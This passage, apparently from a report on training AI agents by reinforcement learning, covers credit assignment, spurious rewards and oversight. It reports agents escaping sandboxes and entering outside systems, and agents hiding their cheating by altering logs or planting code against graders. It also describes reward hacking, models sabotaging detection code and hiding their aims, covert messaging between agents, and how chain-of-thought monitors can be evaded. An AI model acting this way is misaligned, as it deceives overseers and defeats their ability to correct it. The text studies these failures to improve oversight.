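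They also added a bonus for varied token choices, a common way to encourage exploration. The bonus changed none of the failures at low strength and made the model's output incoherent at ten times that strength. Randomness in single tokens mostly changes how a plan is worded, but to complete a lap the agent must follow an unfamiliar plan for many moves in a row.

Rewarding exploration directly appears to work better. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) listed the places, objects and possible actions in each of several simulated environments, including a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They rewarded the agent for the share of the list it discovered, and alternated these exploration episodes with ordinary ones that rewarded completing a task. Agents trained only on task rewards kept returning to a few familiar states, while agents also trained to explore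 covered more of each environment and completed more tasks.

On a real computer, a reward like this would encourage an agent to open every file and test every connection it could reach, which is very close to the probing that OpenAI is trying to eliminate. Developers can safely use such a reward only where the agent can't reach anything that matters.

### Simulated services and actions that can't be undone

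The obvious safeguard for agents, as for robots, is to practise in a simulation. A developer can build copies of a shop, a mail server or a social network with no real users, and reset them after each episode. This is in one respect easier than simulating a robot, because a copied program can run the same code as the original, while a physics simulator can only approximate something like a flexible cable.

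OpenAI's practice social media site shows two of the limits of simulated services. The copy protected the public, who could not see the agent's post. But it left out a function that the task required, which made the task impossible. The agent also changed the computer that the copy ran on, so a computer running a simulated service needs its own protection.

Some jobs are also hard to learn in a completely sealed environment. Programmers download software packages and look up documentation, so OpenAI had given some training tasks limited access to outside material. After the July intrusion, the company barred high-risk tasks from any direct or indirect connection to the internet. Those that need web content can now use only a saved store of it. Simulations also leave out other people. Nobody reads the messages an agent sends from a practice inbox, so unless the grader penalizes misleading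 or pestering people, the agent learns that such messages have no consequences.

A stricter rule would forbid irreversible actions during training. Inside a simulation, almost everything is reversible because the developer can restore a backup. Outside it, an agent can't unsend a message or take back published data, so a developer could withhold those abilities. The line is less clear for ordinary actions, because whether they are reversible depends on the situation. In another of the 2017 gridworlds, a map of only 36 squares, an agent can safely push a box from the west, but pushing it from the north traps the box in a corner for good. The rule would also give the agent no practice in taking irreversible actions carefully, and its future users may want it to send emails and make purchases.

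### Rewards for stopping and one-bit warnings

OpenAI is also making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the earlier example of 16 agents on an impossible task, the 15 that stayed within the limits could then earn a reward by reporting the fault, so the rule-breaker would no longer be the only one rewarded.

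But a reward for stopping can teach an agent to give up on problems it could learn to solve. If stopping always earned 0.3, an agent with a 0.2 chance of solving a difficult problem would do better on average by giving up, and would never improve at that problem. Rewarding a stop only when the task is impossible avoids this, but requires knowing which tasks are impossible. OpenAI had not noticed that some of its own tasks were broken, and for many of the 198 unsolved tasks, it may be that nobody knows whether a solution exists.

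A warning signal requires less knowledge, because it only has to mark an action as dangerous, without giving a reason or an alternative. Gallego tested how much a language model could learn from one such bit per step. In each round, the model attempted a gridworld three times, received its rewards and any warnings, and wrote itself a short set of rules for the next round. It usually behaved safely after one or two rounds. In the final round, a typical run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 triggered no warnings on any of the five maps, though some runs still did on two of them. The rules were in plain English, so a person could check and correct them. One rule was to treat a high reward for crossing the forbidden tile as a trap.

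Without warnings, the same process could make Claude's performance worse. On Boat Race, Claude initially went round the circuit correctly. After two rounds of revising its rules using only the reward, it typically went the wrong way, and its hidden score had fallen from 20 to −10. Its visible reward had also fallen, from 10 to −5, so the new strategy was a bad one rather than a way to gain reward by cheating.

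The experiment is only indirect evidence about training, because Gallego left the model's weights unchanged and let it revise only its instructions. The results don't show that one-bit warnings would steer a policy gradient equally well. Each warning also came after the dangerous action, which on a real computer would be too late to prevent the damage. In one series of runs, the first three attempts set off two or three warnings on each of four maps.

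The warnings in the main experiment were also perfectly accurate, because they came from the hidden score. When Gallego added false alarms to half of the safe steps, the hidden score fell by 15% on average and by 59% on Absent Supervisor. He did not test missed warnings, which he expects to be more harmful. Missed warnings are also more likely on real computers, where a monitor may not recognise a kind of damage nobody anticipated.

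### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued. The company described the costs and delays to its research as significant.

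OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. As of early December, training appears to have continued.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some of them reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. It said the tests had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Tests like these help find faults, but they can't show that none remain, and a more capable model may find routes that the test agents missed.

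The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

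## Which action earned the reward

In OpenAI's 2026 training runs, agents that probed beyond the limits of their tasks sometimes earned a reward. An outcome reward covers the whole episode, so it applied to the ordinary programming in those episodes as well as to the probing. To know what agents learn from such a run, a developer needs to know which actions the reward depended on.

### What credit means

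An action's *credit* is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward after a stated alternative in the same situation, so it depends on which alternative is chosen. The advantage is an action's credit compared with the policy's average behaviour. In the earlier peg example, the straight push had an advantage of 0.3, but its credit compared with the sideways jerk is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

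Zhang surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. By his definition, an action's credit also depends on what follows it, including which policy finishes the episode and which grader scores it. An ambitious first step in a proof might have positive credit if a strong model continues the proof and negative if a weak one does.

### Later rewards, discounts and learned values

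The oldest method is to count only the rewards that come after an action, since the action can't have affected earlier ones. Suppose a robot earns 1 for grasping a part at step 10 and 1 for inserting it at step 40. A movement at step 25 is then credited with the reward for the insertion but not the grasp. This removes noise without making the estimate wrong on average. The method doesn't help with the maths task, where the only reward comes after the last token.

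Discounting removes more noise by assuming that an action matters less to a reward the longer the delay between them. This is reasonable for a short robot task. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, an action 1,000 steps before the reward gets only 0.004% of it. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, that would remove almost all credit from the opening lines, where the model may have chosen the approach that led to success. Discounting therefore reduces noise (variance) but adds *bias*, an error that remains however many episodes the learner averages.

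A learned value function, like the one in PPO, offers another way to reduce noise. If its prediction changes from one situation to the next, that is evidence about the action in between:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and V is the predicted value. If a movement brings the peg to the rim and raises the predicted value from 0.2 to 0.6, that movement gets a credit of about 0.4, even if the gripper drops the peg a second later. The estimate has low variance because it ignores later accidents, but errors in the predictions bias it. Subtracting V(sₜ) from the actual return doesn't depend on predictions about later situations, but it has higher variance because it includes the effects of everything that happened later.

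*Generalised advantage estimation*, which PPO normally uses, blends the two:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ ranges from 0, where only the immediate change in value counts, to 1, where the sum equals the actual return minus V(sₜ). The following invented example uses no discount and shows a three-step maths solution that ends in the right answer.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
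|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.15 | +0.5 |
| Makes a sign error | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Finds and corrects the error | 0.2 | 1 (final reward) | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

With λ at 1, the sign error gets a positive advantage because the final answer was correct. With λ at 0, it gets a negative advantage, but only because the value function's prediction fell after the error. If the prediction had stayed at 0.7, that advantage would have been zero.

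### The same credit for every token

GRPO has no value function to detect such an error. Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and they score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the right answer contained the sign error from the table and then corrected it, the tokens of both the error and the correction would get +1.73. In a wrong answer with nine correct steps and one mistake, all ten steps would get −0.58.

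Equal credit is right on average, apart from the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Sign errors occur more often in failed answers than in successful ones, so over many groups the updates make them less likely. But the updates are noisy, and the noise matters more when a step has a smaller effect. If answers with a certain error pass 20% of the time and answers without it pass 60% of the time, about ten answers of each kind are enough for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If a habit changes the pass rate from 50% to 51%, it takes about 20,000 of each. Training can therefore remove serious errors fairly quickly while small faults persist for a long time.

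The problem gets worse as more actions share one score. Zhang gives typical lengths for several kinds of task.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

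If an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and then works well for sixty turns, every turn gets the same negative advantage. An agent's actions also differ much more in importance than the steps of a calculation do, since choosing the wrong tool can ruin an episode while an untidy output rarely matters. Zhang cites one study in which agents trained on a single score per episode fell into repetitive, safe behaviour, but he does not claim that this is true of long episodes in general.

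### Restarting from the middle of an answer

A developer can measure a step's credit directly by having the policy finish the problem many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. The credit is the success rate from after the step minus the success rate from before it, which compares the step with the policy's average choice at that point. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed from before the step but only 20 of 100 succeed from after it, the step's credit is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. This comparison reveals a bad step even if the original attempt still succeeded.

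During training, VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2025) restarts from intermediate points in an answer and generates several new continuations from each. It uses their average score in place of PPO's learned value function. According to Zhang, VinePPO did better than the PPO versions in the same study on two sets of maths problems.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Sampling five continuations from the start of each step in a 20-step solution produces 100 partial solutions, which together contain about 50 times as many tokens as the original if the steps are equally long. Five is also a small sample. If the true pass rate falls from 60% at one point to 20% at a later one, five continuations from each would show no drop about one time in seven.

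Other methods use fewer restarts. SPO divides an answer only where the reasoning moves from one part of the problem to another, so it has fewer points to compare. SPRO removes one step at a time and estimates how much the chance of a right answer falls. Its reported training efficiency is 3.4 times that of GRPO. However, removing a step tests whether the rest of the solution depends on it, not whether another step would have been better.

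### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of an answer. The best-known early example comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, and the researchers trained a network to predict the labels. They had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the network to pick one.

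The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final results and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. This is good evidence that step labels help a model recognise correct solutions. The experiment didn't use the step scores as rewards for training the language model, which is a harder test because a policy in training can learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes.

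Labels on this scale are expensive, so later projects produced them automatically. Math-Shepherd (2024) restarts a solution after each step and labels the step as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. Once trained on these labels, a process reward model can approximate the restart comparison without generating new continuations.

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 but abandoned them for three reasons, according to its 2025 report. First, general reasoning has no clearly defined steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues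 had tested theirs.

Some of the risk of reward hacking comes from adding up step scores. Suppose a solution has two steps scored 0.9 and one bad step scored 0.1, for a total of 1.9. Adding four trivial steps scored 0.9 raises the total to 5.5 without making the solution any better. PURE, a 2025 method that Zhang describes, scores a solution by its worst remaining step instead of by the sum. The trivial steps then don't raise the score, because the minimum stays at 0.1. The scorer can still be wrong about which step is bad.

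Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, note that a reward for the final answer only weakly constrains the reasoning before it, so a model can reach the right answer through wrong or unnecessary steps. They first trained two small models on worked solutions, rewarding them for filling in missing formulas or putting shuffled steps back in order. The main training then rewarded final answers in the ordinary way, without scoring individual steps.

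Average pass rates were about 10% higher in relative terms than with ordinary training alone (for example, 33% instead of 30%). Nobody had to label steps by hand, though larger language models prepared the exercises. The method gives a model practice with sound reasoning but doesn't identify which steps in its own answers earned the reward.

### Judging an agent's actions in hindsight

Restarts and step scores are harder to use with agents. The value of a search query depends on what the search returns, so it is harder to score than a line of algebra, which a reader can often check directly. To restart an episode from turn 12, a developer has to restore the files, web pages and running programs as they were then, as well as feed the earlier text back to the model.

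One alternative is to train a value function on recorded episodes, as AgentPRM does. The paper reports eight times better sample efficiency than with labels from restarts. SWEET-RL also gives its scorer information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer, but only during training.

Hindsight methods use a language model to review the finished episode. HCAPO has the model write alternative continuations for each turn. C3 replaces one turn with a default action, has a language model estimate how the episode would probably have gone, and takes the difference between the actual reward and the estimated one. These methods don't need to rerun the environment, but their estimates are only as accurate as the reviewing model's predictions. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome isn't enough to distinguish luck from a good decision.

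Even a perfect reviewer may be unable to assign credit from the text of an episode. Zhang proves this with a small example. In a concrete version, an agent can fetch a file from a main or backup server. A status light is green in half the episodes and red in the rest. The agent uses the main server when the light is green and the backup when it is red, and it always succeeds. The written record includes the agent's choice and the reward but not the light.

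Suppose the backup always works and the main server works only when the light is green. Choosing the backup over the main server then has a credit of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If instead the main server always works and the backup works only when the light is red, the same choice has a credit of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Both cases produce identical records, so no amount of such data can show whether choosing the backup helps or hurts.

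The result applies when the record leaves out something that affected both the choice and the outcome, which is common when an agent works with outside software. A developer can solve the problem by restoring the full state from before the choice and trying both actions under the same conditions. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcome is then an unbiased estimate of credit. Restoring the full state is feasible in a sandbox the developer controls, but usually not on a live website.

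### When a rescue rewards the mistake

Human takeovers during robot training can also lead to credit for the wrong actions. Suppose an arm grasps a part badly, an operator takes over and finishes the task, and the episode earns a reward of 1. The learning algorithm passes that reward back to earlier steps, including the bad grasp. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mistake 30 steps before the end can receive a value of about 0.74. The policy then learns to prefer actions that led to a takeover. Luo and colleagues noticed a similar effect when they advised HIL-SERL operators to keep their corrections short.

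*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this credit from the mistake. Its system, PACT, trains a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. If the estimate falls before the operator takes over, PACT marks that stretch as suspect. It then compares the learner's Q estimates for the operator's first action and the action the policy proposed at that moment. If the policy's action has the higher estimate, PACT subtracts the difference from the learning targets for the suspect steps, with larger deductions closer to the end of the stretch.

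For example, if the learner estimates 0.7 for the policy's action and 0.5 for the operator's, the last suspect step loses 0.2 and earlier ones lose less. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the operator's action and away from its own.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rate rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time fell from 81 minutes to 63. The largest gain was on an assembly task, where the success rate rose from 10% to 62.5%.

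This comparison combines the corrected credit with the direct training on human actions, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. PACT also subtracts nothing if the learner overvalues the bad grasp but already ranks the operator's action above the policy's, so that overvaluation goes uncorrected. The correction assumes that the operator was right to take over and chose a better action, but the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this.

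### What a rising reward curve leaves out

Developers usually follow a training run by plotting average reward against the number of updates. A rising curve shows that episodes are scoring better, but not which behaviour changed or why the change helped. Developers can also look up the advantage that each token received, but this does not show which part of an answer earned the reward, because the same advantage applies to everything in the answer, from the key idea to the layout.

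Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that a rising score can be misleading. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. They tested it on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had used. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
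|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. A developer who ran only the first experiment, with correct rewards, would naturally have attributed all 29.1 points to the grader. On Llama and OLMo models, accuracy often stayed flat or fell with the other rewards.

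Part of the explanation was that the Qwen model already tended to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of them contained code, although the model couldn't run any. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" gave much of the same benefit without training, raising accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points.

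With correct rewards, by contrast, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. So two runs with similar rises in accuracy had changed the model in different ways, and the researchers could see this only by examining the answers. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on a 2025 competition whose problems were newer than the models' training data, where the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

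A random reward gives every answer an average advantage of zero, so it is still unclear why it should favour a useful habit. Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping is responsible. With a margin of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This could favour whatever the model already tends to do. In their experiments, runs without clipping didn't show the same steady increase in accuracy and the use of code.

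In Chen and colleagues' own runs, however, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect was far smaller than that of the ordinary update. They argue that strong models benefit because most of their answers are right, so random rewards reinforce fewer wrong ones. A strong Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% before its training became unstable, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen. Their argument explains why random rewards would do less harm to a strong model, but it doesn't explain as well why they would help.

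Memorisation is another possibility. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen never did this on a newer set of problems. The researchers then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

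Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, report that training Qwen models on spurious rewards activates a pathway through the middle and later layers that retrieves memorised answers. This supports memorisation as the explanation for Qwen's gains on familiar benchmarks but doesn't explain gains on new problems.

The starting scores may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format considerably reduced the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, so some of the apparent learning was adjustment to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model with ordinary prompting, which requires no further training.

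*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the starting model matters when everything else is the same. It compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to add more carefully selected data. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On synthetic arithmetic problems, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9.

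Since both versions received identical answers and rewards, the difference must come from the models. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out abilities a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%.

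These best runs make random rewards look more dependable than they are. With the first set of answers, one of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%. The average gain across all 16 runs was 4.5 points, but without that run it was only about 0.4 points. Picking out the successful run also requires a test with correct answers. The results are therefore compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards give no reliable improvement on new problems.

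*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward programs, says it is still unclear what explains these gains because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. According to the review, the studies agree that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

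## What people must check when a model is trained by reward

Developers can read demonstrations before training a model on them. When they train by reward, the model generates its own training data during the run, and each update changes what it generates next, so they can't read the data in advance. Exploration produces behaviour that nobody chose. Because credit is unclear, a reward strengthens everything the model did in the episode, whether or not it helped. Overseers therefore have to find out during or after the run what behaviour the model is being trained on.

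They need to check four things:

- The scoring rule: which outputs would earn a high reward without being what the developer wanted?
- The environment: can the model solve each task in the intended way, and what else can it reach?
- The episodes: what did the model actually do to earn its rewards?
- Generalisation: what does the trained policy do on tasks and in situations outside its training?

People can check the scoring rule and the environment before a run, but only for faults they think to look for. They can check the episodes only once the run has started, and developers can test generalisation only after the policy has learned something.

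### How long the reading would take

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two mid-sized models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on maths problems. Each reinforcement learning run took 200 steps. At every step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems:

200 × 512 × 16 = 1,638,400 answers

Reading all the answers at five minutes each would take one person about 137,000 hours, or some 76 years of full-time work. Five minutes is a low estimate, since an answer could run to 16,384 tokens, roughly 12,000 words. This was an academic experiment on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

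The same study trained both models by imitation on 40,000 worked solutions. Reading those would take one person about 3,300 hours, or just under two years of full-time work. One reading would cover both models because they trained on the same solutions, whereas every reinforcement learning run produces new episodes. A third reinforcement learning run, which added coding problems for the Qwen model, would have taken another 137,000 hours to read.

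Overseers can instead read a random sample, which works well for common behaviour but poorly for rare behaviour. Reading 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, and a behaviour that appears in one answer in 100 would turn up about 30 times. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 100,000 would occur about 16 times in the run, but the sample would have only a 3% chance of including even one case. For a 95% chance, overseers would need to read about 300,000 answers, which would take 25,000 hours.

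Spreading a sample over a whole training run also leaves few answers to read from each step. Three thousand answers over 200 steps is 15 per step, so a new habit present in 1% of answers would appear in the sample about once every seven steps, while training might already be making it more common. Readers can improve their chances by choosing suspicious episodes, such as sudden successes on problems the model used to fail, but they still have to recognise what they find. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other unauthorised messages, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how significant this was.

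### Why search finds gaps in a scoring rule

A scoring rule approximates what the developer wants. On a maths problem, for example, the developer wants sound reasoning, but the scoring program checks only the final answer. Almost any rule gives high scores to some outputs the developer would reject. Reward hacking is when a model learns to produce those outputs.

A model can learn to exploit a flaw in its scoring rule without intending to cheat. In a training run of 1.6 million answers, even a very rare trick may turn up and be rewarded. A person who tested the rule on a few hundred ordinary answers would almost certainly miss it.

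Reinforcement then makes the rare trick common. Suppose that honest attempts at a hard type of problem succeed 1% of the time, and that a trick always succeeds but the model uses it only once in 1,000 attempts. The trick then accounts for about 9% of the successes. If each round of training made the model use each method in proportion to its share of the successes, the model would use the trick in 9% of attempts after one round and 91% after two. Real updates are smaller, and this calculation ignores improvement in honest attempts. On an easier problem, where honest attempts succeeded half the time, the trick would need ten rounds to pass 50% under the same assumptions. A gap in the scoring rule therefore does the most damage on tasks the model can't yet do honestly, and developers need such tasks to improve the model.

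Most of the cheating that OpenAI found in its training runs consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a program's saved history. These methods were less elaborate than the copied software library described earlier. The company notes that cheating is hard to distinguish from legitimate problem-solving, because a good agent should often look for shortcuts.

Some agents in OpenAI's later evaluations also tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. They tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, or to insert malicious code into the environment where the grader ran. None of the log tampering that OpenAI observed affected the records its graders and monitors used, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

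How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR found that OpenAI's o3 tried to exploit the scoring in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that cheating was easier on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring function. The figures describe a finished model from 2025, so they don't show how often today's models cheat during training.

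Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models on the gridworlds described earlier, without further training. On the map where the supervisor is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted. The prompts did not state the goal, so some of this gap could come from misunderstanding. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling one large Qwen model to complete laps of the Boat Race circuit, and its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, about half the maximum. Clearer instructions helped a lot but did not make up for the model's other failings, since a stronger version that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without being told the goal.

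An independent test can reveal some reward hacking even when nobody has read the episodes. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and accuracy diverge, Verma recommends first examining each component of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour. The test also has to be large enough. In another of Verma's cases, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

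### What the policy does outside its training tasks

People must check a model's behaviour on other kinds of task as well as in its training episodes, because training on one kind of task also changes behaviour on others. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems, and both got better at maths. On many tasks outside maths, however, one model improved where the other got worse, so success in training did not reliably predict performance elsewhere.

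They also compared how the Qwen model solved problems before and after training. They sampled 16 answers from each version to 240 questions and had a language model describe the strategy in each answer. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The largest falls were on programming questions. On one, the original model used three strategies across its 16 answers, and the trained model used the same one every time. This version had trained only on maths, so an overseer who read every training episode would have seen no programming.

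Training also produced new strategies. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been rare before training rather than absent, since a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

A model can get a good test score for the wrong reason. One of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, which happens on a tile marked I. The reasoning version of Qwen got a hidden score of 41, close to the maximum, by walking straight onto the tile. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, and when the episode ended, it concluded that it had picked the object up. From the score alone, the model would have seemed to accept being shut down.

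### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

Anthropic studied a more serious form of generalisation in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or through the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from the training of Claude models, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests never ran properly.

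As expected, the model learned to cheat. As it cheated more, it also showed more misconduct of other kinds in tests, although nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the work. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about appearing well behaved while hiding other aims. Their explanation is that the model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing the cheating strengthened the rest.

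Standard safety training with human feedback only partly solved the problem. The model behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so an overseer who tested it only in conversation would have approved it.

Three measures worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, changing one line of the instructions reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This fits the explanation based on association, because the cheating no longer amounted to breaking the rules.

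The study was designed to make cheating likely, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training leads to such behaviour. But it gives developers a reason to take minor cheating seriously. When a model skips the tests on a practice exercise, it does no harm there, but rewarding it for this may change how it behaves elsewhere.

Tests before release also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Employees saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole episodes before it restored limited access. Each new test covers a failure that someone has already seen, so checks on generalisation have to continue after training ends.

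### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act, and they often state their plans openly in it. The OpenAI agents that tried to deceive the grader were very explicit about it in their reasoning. Software can scan far more of this text than people can read.

In August 2026, OpenAI made such monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of its leading models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. When they find something suspicious, automated investigators that use more compute examine the reasoning, the tool actions and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes.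 For the most serious alerts, it calls in its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies substantially between workloads. If generating a run's episodes took 1,000 GPU-hours, monitoring would take about 200 more. This is a substantial expense for a large run, but paying people to do the same work would be prohibitively expensive.

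A monitor could save people a lot of reading, as an invented example shows. Suppose it examines 1,638,400 episodes, 16 of which contain serious misconduct. It catches all 16 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the harmless episodes. People then have about 1,650 alerts to read. At five minutes each, that takes under 140 hours, whereas reading every episode would take about 137,000. But only about one alert in 100 is real, and people could not pause the run for every alert, so it makes sense to rank alerts by severity, as OpenAI does.

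OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have called in its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. At the time, the company monitored many of its training runs but not that evaluation. The estimate is encouraging, but it is the company's own and concerns an incident it had already studied in detail. A monitor may do worse on misconduct that nobody has seen before.

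A model's reasoning is also useful as evidence only while the model has no incentive to disguise it. OpenAI researchers showed in 2025 that penalising a model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from the graders that assign reward, but they sometimes fail. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders in some of OpenAI's training runs had access to the chain of thought by accident. Anthropic made the same mistake with three of its models. OpenAI argued that its mistake had not made its models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed. Even so, two leading developers broke a rule they were trying to follow, so overseers need to check the training code as well as the model.

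Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now measures *monitorability* during training and before release. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on shared capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing one. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

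### Grading how the task was done

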